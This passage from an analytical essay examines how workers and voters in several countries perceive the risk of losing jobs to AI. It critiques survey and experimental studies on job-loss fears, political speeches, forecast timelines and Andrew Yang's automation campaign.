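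Layoff data also miss any fall in the hiring of young people. Human resources executives say that AI's effects show up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to SIEPR. Reduced hiring would not make the 20% estimate accurate, because the question was about losing a job, not failing to find one. But AI could still do considerable damage even if workers are wrong about layoffs.

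A layoff also does more harm when hiring is weak. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that since the arrival of language models, rates of finding a job and of switching jobs had fallen more among workers highly exposed to AI than among others. These workers could have more to fear from losing their jobs even if layoffs had not become more likely. It is uncertain how much AI contributed to these declines, and a Brookings review judged the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive.

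### Job loss from any cause

The 20% can also be compared with workers' estimates of their chance of losing their job for any reason, but Hartley and colleagues give inconsistent figures for these estimates. In their introduction, they put the chance at 16–18% a year. Later they cite 13% for 2024, from a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and an actual rate of 16% a year from another survey. In their conclusion, they say that 20% is slightly above the actual rate over two years, although 16% a year could produce a two-year rate as high as 29%.

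The New York Fed's data support the 13% figure. Workers' average estimate of their chance of losing their job was 15.2% in December 2025, according to Ryser's *Job Worries Mount, Short-Term Inflation Views Rise*, and 13.8% in August 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026). CEIC's *United States Survey of Consumer Expectations* gives an average of 13.4% from June 2013 to December 2025, with a peak of 20.9% in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic. All of these figures except the peak are below the 16–18% range.

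The New York Fed asks about one year, and Hartley and colleagues asked about two. If the risk of losing a job for any reason stayed at 13.8% each year, it would be about 26% over two years. A 20% risk from AI would leave only six points for recessions, closures and ordinary dismissals. But those other causes accounted for nearly all of the risk before ChatGPT, when the total was about the same. If workers believed that AI had added a 20% risk, their answers to the New York Fed's general question should have risen a good deal.

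The two surveys used different samples, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The wording probably matters too. A question that names AI draws attention to it, and some people who have no idea of the answer choose 50%. People's expectations also seem easy to change. *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in the United States and Japan in which people revised their expectations after receiving information about how many jobs AI might replace.

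Workers do seem to judge the familiar risk of losing a job reasonably well. Koşar and van der Klaauw (2023), in *Workers' Perceptions of Earnings Growth and Employment Risk*, examined ten years of New York Fed data and found that the perceived risk of layoff jumped when the pandemic began, fell below its earlier level by 2021, and was higher where local unemployment was higher. The 13% expected for 2024 was fairly close to the actual 16%, and if anything too low. Workers have much less to go on when they estimate the part of the risk due to AI.

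Here too, people's views of the country differ from their views of their own jobs. Derby (2026) reported in *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels* that in October 2026, Americans' estimate of the chance that unemployment would rise was the highest since April 2020, but their estimate of the chance of losing their own job was still relatively low.

### What people learn from using AI

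Hartley and colleagues found that among workers who used AI on the job, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of their chance of losing their job. They compared people of similar age, sex, race and education in the same broad group of occupations. The median user spent only five hours a week with AI, so differences in hours explain a small part of the variation in these estimates.

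Fear also varied with how people used AI. Among the more fearful half of users, 34% used it for writing, compared with 49% of the less fearful half. Programming was more common among the more fearful half, at 17% compared with 13%. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people learn about the risk by watching AI work. Managers who use it to polish emails see a helpful tool, but programmers watch it do the central part of their job when it writes working code.

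This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Frightened workers may use AI more to keep up. Jobs also differ within a broad occupational group, and those in which people use AI most may be most at risk. Hartley and colleagues' objection to the Anthropic score applies here too. If struggling firms push their staff to use AI, those workers will use it heavily and have good reason to fear for their jobs, whatever they learn from the software.

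Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that American AI users expected AI to replace a larger share of jobs than non-users did, by about five percentage points. It found no such difference in Japan.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* suggests that workers' worry about losing their jobs to AI is also related to how much they benefit from it. The paper uses survey questions put to the New York Fed's panel of about 1,300 household heads. The share of workers worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to 10% a year later. Among workers with some exposure to AI, an estimated 21% of those who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive were worried, compared with about 6% of those who strongly agreed and about 6% of those who strongly disagreed.

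People in the middle may have seen AI take over some of their tasks without becoming more valuable to their employers. Those who gained most used AI for even more of their tasks but worried far less, so people are not always frightened when they see AI do their work. But this group was only 6% of the sample, fewer than 80 people.

Such fears can affect behaviour even if they are mistaken. Fear of losing a job to AI affected how much households expected to save over the following year, according to the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026).

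### Whether fear falls on the exposed occupations

Even if workers overestimate the risk as a group, they may be right about which occupations face more of it. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers in more exposed occupations put their chance of losing their job to AI at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed ones. Gallup also found more fear in exposed occupations, and the gap began to widen in early 2026.

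*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports the same pattern over a longer time horizon. The pollster More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier waves of automation mostly threatened routine manual work, so people seem to have noticed that AI is different. Jacobs writes that the result is in "complete alignment" with evidence on which occupations AI could automate.

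That is too strong for a comparison of two such broad groups. The white-collar group includes managers, clerks, salespeople and farm owners, whose exposure to AI varies widely. India's online sample may also have widened the gap, because it was 84% white-collar, compared with 65–71% in the other countries, and Indian respondents were more concerned about automation.

The pattern is less clear in narrower categories. In the Boston Fed's survey, worry was highest in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%), where language models are not an obvious replacement for staff, and was only 2% in education. Among AI users in the survey by Hartley and colleagues, software developers put their risk at 26% and lawyers at 11%, although lawyers were among the most likely to use AI for writing, a large part of their work.

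Workers seem to be roughly right about which broad types of job are more at risk, but they underestimate how much the risk differs between them. Even in the less exposed half of occupations, workers put their chance of losing their job to AI by March 2028 at 16% on average. If that were accurate, about one in six of them would lose their jobs, although they are the workers AI is least able to replace.

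## What voters in three countries know, and whether they will act

People can misjudge the risk to their own jobs and still have sensible views about what governments should do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, just before the US presidential election. They asked people what they knew about AI and automation and what they wanted politicians to do, and tested whether a political speech would change their views or move them to sign a petition. They concluded that politicians avoid the subject because they have little to gain from it. The survey is informative about what people know and think, but it is weak evidence about what politicians could gain.

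### Two factual questions

Respondents could earn an extra half dollar or half euro for a correct answer, so they had some reason to try. One question was how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers in 2022. Battiston and colleagues accepted any answer within five of the correct number. About 12% of people came that close, and most people guessed too high.

Another question was about how systems such as ChatGPT work. The correct answer was that they are very large models that predict patterns in text, pictures and videos. The wrong answers were that they had developed a form of intelligence by replicating how the brain works, and that they used an elaborate set of pre-defined rules. Only 24% chose the correct answer. Random guessing would have produced 33%, so at least one wrong answer must have been more popular than the right one. The answer about the brain is an understandable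 mistake, because engineers build these models from "neural networks", and the name suggests a brain.

Battiston and colleagues offered no "don't know" option, so it is hard to tell people who held a mistaken belief from people who didn't know. Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023) reports a similar question that did include one. 32% of Americans knew how language models produce answers and 53% said they were not sure, so about two thirds of those who chose an answer were right. Many of the people who gave Battiston and colleagues a wrong answer may have had no view until they had to pick an answer.

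*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) describes a later US poll in which 28% of respondents knew that a chatbot guesses which words should come next. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly, so people do not seem to learn how AI works by using it.

### Opinions about jobs and government

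Even so, most people were willing to predict how AI would affect jobs. Battiston and colleagues asked by what percentage AI would raise or lower the number of jobs over the next five years, and 66% predicted a fall while 24% predicted a rise. The researchers counted any answer within five points of zero as no change, so the 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs by more than about one in 20 by late 2029. That is a much more specific forecast than the "fewer jobs" that Pew asked about.

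People sounded less certain when they described in their own words how AI and automation were affecting the number, quality and pay of jobs. Thirty-seven percent were pessimistic, 23% saw both good and bad effects and 11% were optimistic. The other 30% said they did not know or gave answers the researchers could not classify. This question also covered quality and pay, but the difference suggests that some of the 66% had no firm expectation until researchers asked them for a number.

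Among the 3,304 people who read no speech, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The question was yes-or-no, and "intervene" could mean taxing robots or subsidising them. Demand for government action seems to have lasted. In a May 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, about 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### Whether voters need to know these facts

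Battiston and colleagues concluded that the public knows very little about AI and automation. That is fair for the two questions they asked, but a voter could answer both correctly without knowing whether AI is affecting employment. The number of factory robots has little to do with how language models affect office work. Knowing how a chatbot works is more useful, mainly because it gives users a reason to check its answers. It might also help voters a little, since someone who thinks ChatGPT follows fixed rules could wrongly conclude that it can do only what its programmers foresaw.

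Voters choosing between candidates would find it more useful to know whether unemployment has risen, which workers are having trouble finding jobs, what the proposed remedies cost and how the candidates have voted. Battiston and colleagues tested none of this. People may do better on such questions, as nearly half of the British public did when King's College London asked about entry-level vacancies. In the three-country survey, people who knew little about AI and automation responded to the speeches much as others did, so knowledge of those subjects may not matter much to political opinions.

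Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, studied who people thought would gain and lose from AI. In November 2023, they asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what would happen to profits, prices, product quality, skills, wages and hiring when a firm adopted AI, then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 37.5%, thought AI would replace workers' skills and harm consumers while firms profited. Another 33.5% thought it would mostly make workers better at their jobs, 17% did not know, and 12% expected little change.

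People who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to favour taxing and regulating it, and also cutting immigration. Those who expected it to help workers were more likely to favour education and retraining. Most of these beliefs are forecasts, so they cannot show who is well informed.

Better information can also push people in different political directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen Americans and Germans scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The findings made people less worried, but they raised demand for policy in some groups and lowered it in others, depending on what people had believed beforehand. A campaign to inform voters could therefore reduce their worry without bringing them closer to agreement on what to do.

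### Three speeches by an invented politician

After the factual questions, Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read one of three short speeches or none. In the optimistic speech, a politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, dismissed "misplaced fears" and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the effects uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Readers had to pass a short quiz on the speech before continuing.

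Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, chose from a list of nine policies, and said whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the speeches. The table shows the effect of each speech, in percentage points, compared with reading no speech. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Speech and outcome | All | United States | Germany | Italy |
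|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: wants intervention | −2.6* | −5.7* | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Balanced: wants intervention | +4.0* | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5* |
| Pessimistic: wants intervention | +6.7* | +6.3* | +2.7 | +10.8* |
| Optimistic: would sign a petition | −3.0* | −5.1* | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Balanced: would sign a petition | −3.5* | −5.1* | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic: would sign a petition | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

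The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention from 64% to about 71%. It also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they gave their reasons. The balanced speech had a similar but smaller effect, although it covered AI's benefits and harms about equally. The optimistic speech lowered demand only among people who were already pessimistic.

None of the speeches significantly changed people's estimates of the chance of losing their own job within five years. As in the opinion polls, people seem to have been thinking about society rather than their own jobs when they asked for government action. They also had no clear remedy in mind. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education.

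Battiston and colleagues describe the results as similar in the three countries. But none of the speeches clearly affected demand for intervention in Germany, and the fall in willingness to sign was significant only in the United States. Each national sample was about a third of the total, so these differences could be due to chance.

When 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey about two months later, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or which policies they preferred. A few paragraphs by an unknown speaker would not normally have a lasting effect, and the US election had taken place between the surveys.

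### Promised and actual signatures

Fewer people said they would sign a petition after reading the optimistic or balanced speech, which is why Battiston and colleagues subtitled their paper "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential". The pessimistic speech, the closest of the three to a warning about job losses, did not have this effect.

Even the fall in signing after the other two speeches may be partly due to the quiz, which people who read no speech did not have to take. The study's public pre-registration, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), set a target of 2,900 people per group. The survey was completed by 3,304 people in the group that read no speech, but by only 2,650 to 2,773 in each of the others, probably because some gave up at the quiz. If those who gave up were also people who readily sign things, their departure alone would have made the speeches appear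 to reduce signing.

Battiston and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, sex, education, income and employment, which made the effects slightly stronger but could not correct for differences in patience or care. They also repeated the analysis without people who had made several mistakes in the quiz. The falls in willingness to sign roughly doubled, to 6.4 and 6.5 points, and the small rise after the pessimistic speech became a fall of 1.6 points. They took this to mean that the speeches had more effect on attentive readers. But people who read no speech took no quiz, so careless respondents were removed only from the three groups that read one. Willingness to sign was then lower in all three than in the group that read nothing, as one would expect if careless people are quicker to say yes.

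Comparing the speeches with one another is safer, since everyone who read one took a quiz. People who read the pessimistic speech were about four points more willing to sign than those who read either of the others.

Other researchers found the opposite. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) used survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to see AI as replacing labour rather than creating work, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. In the paper's experiment with 400 Americans, a message about AI replacing labour made people less willing to engage politically with future AI developments than a message about AI creating work. This experiment was much smaller than the three-country one, and the two measured different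 things. The pessimistic speech in the three-country experiment also came with a promise to protect workers, which may have made political action seem less futile.

Across the three countries, almost 43% of the sample, or about 4,900 people, said they would sign a petition. Only 320 did, which is about 3% of the sample and about one in 15 of those who had said they would.

The survey's design made this gap larger than it might have been. Battiston and colleagues wanted to provide the link as soon as people agreed to sign, but the polling company did not allow it. People saw the link only on the final screen, after several more pages of questions on subjects such as their income, religion and social media use. They then had to leave an anonymous survey and put their name to a public petition. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that people would worry less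 about being identified. More people would probably have signed if the link had appeared immediately, but there is no way to know how many.

Battiston and colleagues scaled the signatures up to the whole population and estimated 6.8 million in the United States. This estimate would be reasonable only if someone showed the petition to every American, as the researchers did with their paid survey participants.

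The researchers also could not tell which speech the 320 signers had read, though they had planned in the pre-registration to try matching signatures to respondents by time. Their mobilisation results therefore show only what people said they would do, and more than nine in ten of those who said they would sign did not.

### Whether the speeches reduced polarisation

Battiston and colleagues also concluded that the speeches reduced polarisation, an outcome that does not appear in the public part of the pre-registration. They measured it by multiplying the share of people on the optimistic side by the share on the pessimistic side, and then by four, which gives 1 if half the people are on each side and 0 if one side is empty. Polarisation was 0.33 for the opinions that people had expressed in their own words, excluding those who did not know. It was about 0.17 for the real signatures, of which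 52% were on the balanced petition, 36% on the pessimistic one and 12% on the optimistic one.

This measure reflects how evenly people divide between two camps, so it also falls when one camp shrinks. Among those who signed one of the two one-sided petitions, pessimists outnumbered optimists by three to one, which a politician might well see as an opportunity. When Battiston and colleagues calculated the measure from the petitions people said they would sign, it fell after the optimistic and balanced speeches but rose very slightly after the pessimistic one.

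### Whether politicians have little to gain

Battiston and colleagues used these results to explain why parties had said so little about AI. In their view, populist parties look for divisive issues, and most voters were moderate about AI. Centre-left and centre-right parties could not easily respond with their usual policies on redistribution and regulation, because the speeches had not increased demand for them much. Nobody yet knew who would win or lose from AI, so it was safer for politicians to wait.

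The evidence that parties were silent came from party leaders' Facebook posts since 2020 and the main parties' most recent national election programmes. The researchers assigned each post to a single main topic, so a post about wages that mentioned AI might not have counted as a post about AI. The Italian programmes were from the 2022 election, two months before ChatGPT came out, so the parties need not have had a political reason to leave out chatbots.

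Politicians were also already starting to talk about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. Their figures imply that the share of speeches about AI and work tripled, from about 0.2% in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026. The share is still small, but parliaments discuss hundreds of subjects. Parties had also begun to take different sides. Among speeches that expressed a clear view of what AI meant for work, about nine in ten from the radical left described a threat, while 80–86% of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunities.

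The idea that populists would not discuss the subject therefore fits the radical right better than the radical left. Chueri and Törnberg also found that few politicians talked about helping people who lose their jobs. Compensation, such as unemployment benefits or shorter working hours, made up 2.3% of the responses they recorded, while promoting and investing in AI made up 55.2%.

Borwein and colleagues disagreed with Battiston and colleagues, arguing that divisions over AI were ready for politicians to exploit. In the United States, people who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020 than those who expected it to help them. In Canada, they were more likely to have supported the left-wing New Democratic Party in 2021. But both elections took place before ChatGPT, so these votes can hardly have been a response to politicians' positions on AI.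 The results show which parties already have voters who might respond to warnings about AI, but not whether such warnings would win votes.

Battiston and colleagues did not test this either. The politician in their experiment had no name or party, and they did not ask people whether they would vote for him or her. Voters often judge a message by whether they already support or dislike the party behind it, so a speech by Trump or by the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders could divide people in a way that an anonymous one would not. The speeches also gave no date for the changes they predicted, unlike the warnings in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

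The more direct evidence for their argument comes from earlier research they cite by Borwein and others, which found that promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring. But a candidate can gain from an issue even if another issue would work better, and voters in the 2026 campaign may not respond as the 2024 electorate did.

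## Whether warnings that AI is coming sooner change minds

The pessimistic speech that Battiston and colleagues tested predicted job losses without giving a date. Many real warnings include one, as when Amodei spoke of five years, presumably in the hope that a nearer threat will worry the public more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 and found that the date made little difference. In other studies, expert estimates, demonstrations of AI and short films have changed people's minds, but they seldom increased support for helping workers who lose their jobs.

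### One warning with three dates

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace people in many occupations, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival year of this "transformative AI" was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group, the control, received no timeline.

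Respondents then estimated when automation would reach their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone).

The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a forecast, taken together, were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but did not differ from it in policy preferences.

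UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) described the results less carefully. It reported that shorter timelines had made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 forecast had significantly raised worry. Menon and Zhang suggested that people might have found 2060 more believable than a claim of imminent disruption.

That may be true, but the results do not show that the 2060 text worked better than the others. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. With two groups of that size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 5.6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers. If one text raised worry by six points and another by four, only the first effect would be statistically significant, even though the two-point difference between the texts could easily be chance. The safest reading is that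 the warnings had a small effect and that the date they gave made almost no difference.

The groups were also too small for the policy results to rule out modest effects. The pessimistic speech in the three-country experiment raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points, and Menon and Zhang could only just have detected an effect of that size on a yes-or-no question. Their results make it unlikely that giving people an early date changes opinion dramatically, but the study could have missed an effect of three or four points.

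### Whether people believed the dates

Readers told in March 2024 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 could believe it only if they accepted that software engineers and nurses might both be replaceable in less than three years. Those who found this absurd had no reason to change their minds about retraining. Specialists would mostly have agreed with them. Even in 2026, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AGI around 2050, much closer to the 2060 date in another text than to 2026. With 2026 nearly over, there has been no wave of mass job losses.

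Respondents' own estimates suggest that many did not believe the 2026 forecast. According to UC Merced, people who read about rapid progress predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but their expectations did not change meaningfully. If they had accepted the 2026 date, many of their estimates should have moved by years. The experiment shows that a few paragraphs cannot easily persuade people that AI is close. It is a much weaker test of what people would want from government if they were persuaded. Menon and Zhang acknowledged that they had not tested how credible people found the forecasts.

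Disbelief is probably not the whole explanation, though. In a series of studies published in 2022, Zhang found that information about the risks of automation, whether general or specific to the reader's job, changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences (summarised in Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, *Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024).

The reasons to expect timing to matter were also weaker than they seemed in 2024. Menon and Zhang drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* reports a test of the theory on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. The effect of distance in time was probably no larger than 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), compared with 0.92 in the original study. The test measured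 how abstractly people thought, not how much they worried, but it weakens the case for expecting a nearer date to make a threat feel much more real.

A larger experiment on AI does not show that people worry more about a harm when they expect it sooner, because it compared different harms as well as different dates. *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, from Neuroscience News, reports that more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI's dangers and were more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss and disinformation than about future threats to humanity. A person could fear unemployment more than extinction and still be no more worried about unemployment in 2030 than in 2060.

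### Expert estimates in the United States and Japan

Aoki and colleagues tested how forecasts of how many jobs AI will replace affect people's own estimates, in experiments published by the Bank for International Settlements. Full-time employees aged 20 to 59 estimated the share of jobs that generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. They then read a figure from "a well-known study" for the share of jobs AI could replace in the future, either 14% or 47%, and answered again. The main analysis covered 2,399 people in the United States and 1,726 in Japan, who took part in May and early June 2024. Most worked in office, technical or creative jobs.

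On average, people revised their beliefs, as Aoki and colleagues concluded, but 46% of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese gave exactly the same ten-year estimate as before. Even more people did not change their one-year estimate, and about one in five Americans moved it away from the figure they had just read.

The people who changed their estimates moved the average only slightly. For each point by which the expert figure exceeded a person's first estimate, the ten-year estimate rose by about 0.07 points in the United States and 0.11 in Japan. (Aoki and colleagues' text gives the effect as 10 points, evidently a slip for 0.1.) The two expert figures were 33 points apart, so reading the higher one instead of the lower one raised the average ten-year estimate by about 2.3 points in the United States and 3.6 in Japan.

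Respondents who changed their minds in this experiment were also not necessarily better informed. The 47% figure came from Frey and Osborne in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT, and the 14% figure came from a Goldman Sachs analysis. Both were estimates of exposure, but Aoki and colleagues changed "exposed" to "replaced" because they thought respondents might interpret "exposed" in different ways. They acknowledged that "replaced" could make AI seem more threatening. The change also turned a measure of which jobs AI might affect into something close to a forecast of job losses.

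The information had some effect on plans in Japan, where 75% of those who read the higher figure were willing to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of those who read the lower one. Some who read the higher figure may have seen learning the tool as a way to protect themselves. In the United States, the share was 63% in both groups. Aoki and colleagues did not ask what governments should do, so their experiment cannot show whether people who expect more job losses also want more government protection.

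Danish workers reacted similarly. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, surveyed 100,000 people in 11 exposed occupations and told some of them how experts assessed ChatGPT. This changed workers' beliefs but had limited other effects.

### Showing people the technology

*What If You See It?* (2025), an unpublished experiment by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig, showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation, so they did not have to trust a forecast. Battiston and colleagues report that the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation and regulation of AI, but not support for traditional redistribution. They do not report how large the effects were.

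Gallego and other colleagues had found something similar in a 2022 experiment that included no demonstration. According to Haslberger and colleagues, information about technological risks in that experiment raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating the people it harmed. Workers who think a machine threatens their job may prefer keeping the job to receiving benefits after losing it. Restricting the machine is also the more obvious remedy. They would want redistribution as well only if they trusted the state to pay them and accepted the taxes that go with it.

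Haslberger and colleagues let people try the technology and got almost the opposite results. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age people in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. All of them improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

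Haslberger and colleagues had expected the ChatGPT group to become more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to AI. The group was no more afraid, thought better of AI and was less likely to want government limits on it. But its members also supported progressive social policies more and placed themselves further to the left. The researchers suggested that users expected to benefit personally but worried about other workers. The researchers had not registered this explanation before the experiment, so it needs a separate test.

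The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the contrast. Anelli and colleagues' participants watched a model do their own work, which may have made them feel replaceable. The British participants used a tool to help with tasks that weren't tied to any particular job, and as early users they may have felt ahead of other workers. Both groups saw what AI could do, so a demonstration does not always push opinion in the same direction. The link that Hartley and colleagues found between heavy use of AI at work and fear of losing a job is also harder to interpret, because using AI did not by itself produce that fear in Britain.

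### Managers and the displacement video

Managers can act on a warning without waiting for a government. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. They randomly assigned each manager to watch one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarised research on AI and productivity, another summarised research on exposure to AI and its early effects on employment, and the control gave general facts about AI companies.

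The video on displacement reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The pessimistic speech in the three-country experiment raised demand for intervention by about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect on managers was roughly three times as large, although the two outcomes are very different.

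The video also reduced managers' staffing intentions, by 0.2 standard deviations, although fear that AI would displace workers might have led them to protect jobs. Those who had been planning to hire cut back the most. Merritt and colleagues think managers held back on both AI and hiring because they preferred to keep things as they were. If real managers respond to warnings in this way, the warnings could keep some workers from being hired. But the researchers measured intentions, on five-point scales immediately after the video, and some managers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

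The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because managers already believed most of its message. Before watching anything, more than 70% felt positive about AI and more than half expected it to help workers, while only 13% expected it to displace them. The video did increase enthusiasm among managers whose teams did not use AI much.

| Experiment | Participants | What they read, saw or did | What changed | What did not |
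|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | US adults, March 2024 | Forecasts for 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Concern, slightly, with all dates combined | Support for retraining, basic income or limits on automation |
| Aoki and colleagues | US and Japanese employees, 2024 | An estimate that AI could replace 14% or 47% of jobs | Expected job losses, slightly; willingness to use AI in Japan | Willingness to use AI in the US |
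| Anelli and colleagues | Workers | Video of AI doing a core task of their job | Support for taxing automation and regulating AI | Support for redistribution |
| Haslberger and colleagues | British ChatGPT account holders, July 2023 | Did tasks with ChatGPT | Warmer views of AI; more support for social policy | Fear for own job |
| Merritt and colleagues | US and British managers, November 2025 | Video on displacement | Lower plans for AI use and for staffing | – |

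We can't tell from these results whether demonstrating AI changes minds more than telling people about it. Merritt and colleagues' video told managers about research and had a large effect, and the demonstrations concerned different tasks and different people from the forecasts. A fair comparison would give some workers a forecast for their occupation and others a demonstration of AI doing the same work. The larger effects came when people were judging something close to what they had just seen, such as whether to restrict a technology or use it in their own team. Opinions on the welfare state were harder to change, except in the British experiment.

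### Whether the 2024 result still holds

Menon and Zhang called the public's expectations "remarkably stable", according to UC Merced, but they acknowledged that a survey that questions people only once cannot show stability. Later Pew and Gallup polls found growing pessimism about jobs, which suggests that opinion has changed. Warnings may have contributed, but so may weak hiring, news of layoffs and people's own experience of AI.

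A repeat of the experiment could now find a larger effect. Many more people have seen AI do useful work, so an early date may sound less like science fiction than it did in March 2024. A repeat could also find no effect again, this time because the control group had already heard the warning. Merritt and colleagues' productivity video seems to have failed for this reason. In that case, a second null result would not show that people had rejected the message.

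The result for retraining and basic income seems the most likely to hold, because Zhang's earlier studies also found that warnings left policy preferences unchanged. The result for limits on automation is less certain, because support for restricting technology rose in both Gallego's earlier experiment and the study of occupation-specific videos. In a new test, researchers would have to record whether readers believed the date they were given, and question them again some months later, because the effects of the political speeches did not last.

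## Andrew Yang's campaign and the podcasts that carried it, 2018 to 2020

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held elected office, warned about automation for about two years, whereas the people in these experiments spent only a few minutes with a warning. He sought the 2020 Democratic nomination for US president, arguing that automation was destroying jobs and that the government should pay every adult $1,000 a month. Few people had heard of him until he appeared on two popular podcasts. His campaign shows what a warning about automation can achieve outside a survey, although it was not a controlled experiment and much else was happening at the time.

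### Yang's argument

Yang made his case at length in Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (March 2018). US manufacturing employment had fallen from about 17 million to 12 million between 2000 and 2015, and he blamed automation for 80% of the loss. He thought the job losses had made Donald Trump president, because millions of the lost jobs had been in swing states such as Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

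Yang expected truck driving to be automated next. By his figures, it employed 3.5 million people, 94% of them men, with an average age of 49, and automating it would be worth $168 billion a year. Reason's *Put 'Humanity First,' Demands 2020 Democratic Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang* quotes him predicting that self-driving cars alone would cause riots, and that the same thing was about to happen to workers in shops, call centres, fast food, insurance and accounting.

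His remedy was a universal basic income of $12,000 a year, which he called the Freedom Dividend. Fortune explained that people who chose to receive it would have to give up benefits such as food stamps. Yang put the cost at about $2 trillion a year. Existing income support would cover $500 billion of this, and a 10% value-added tax would cover up to $800 billion. He expected economic growth and lower spending on prisons, homelessness and emergency health care to help with the rest. But $2 trillion would pay for only about 167 million people, and the country had well over 200 million adults.

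Yang did not think the public needed much convincing that technology threatened jobs. He told the Carnegie Council that in a recent survey 70% of Americans expected technology to eliminate many more jobs than it created over the next ten years. He saw politicians as the obstacle. Some had told him "We can't talk about that", because the remedies were drastic enough to seem extreme. If he was right, a campaign could do little to raise awareness of the risk, but it could make the risk a more prominent issue and win support for a particular remedy.

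### What economists disputed

Yang often said that automation had destroyed four million manufacturing jobs in a handful of swing states. Timm (2019), in *Andrew Yang's campaign is all about 'math.'*, checked this against government data and found that the five states Yang named in an October 2019 debate had lost about 1.09 million manufacturing jobs from all causes between 2000 and October 2016. Yang's campaign replied that he had meant the whole country, which had lost 4.9 million.

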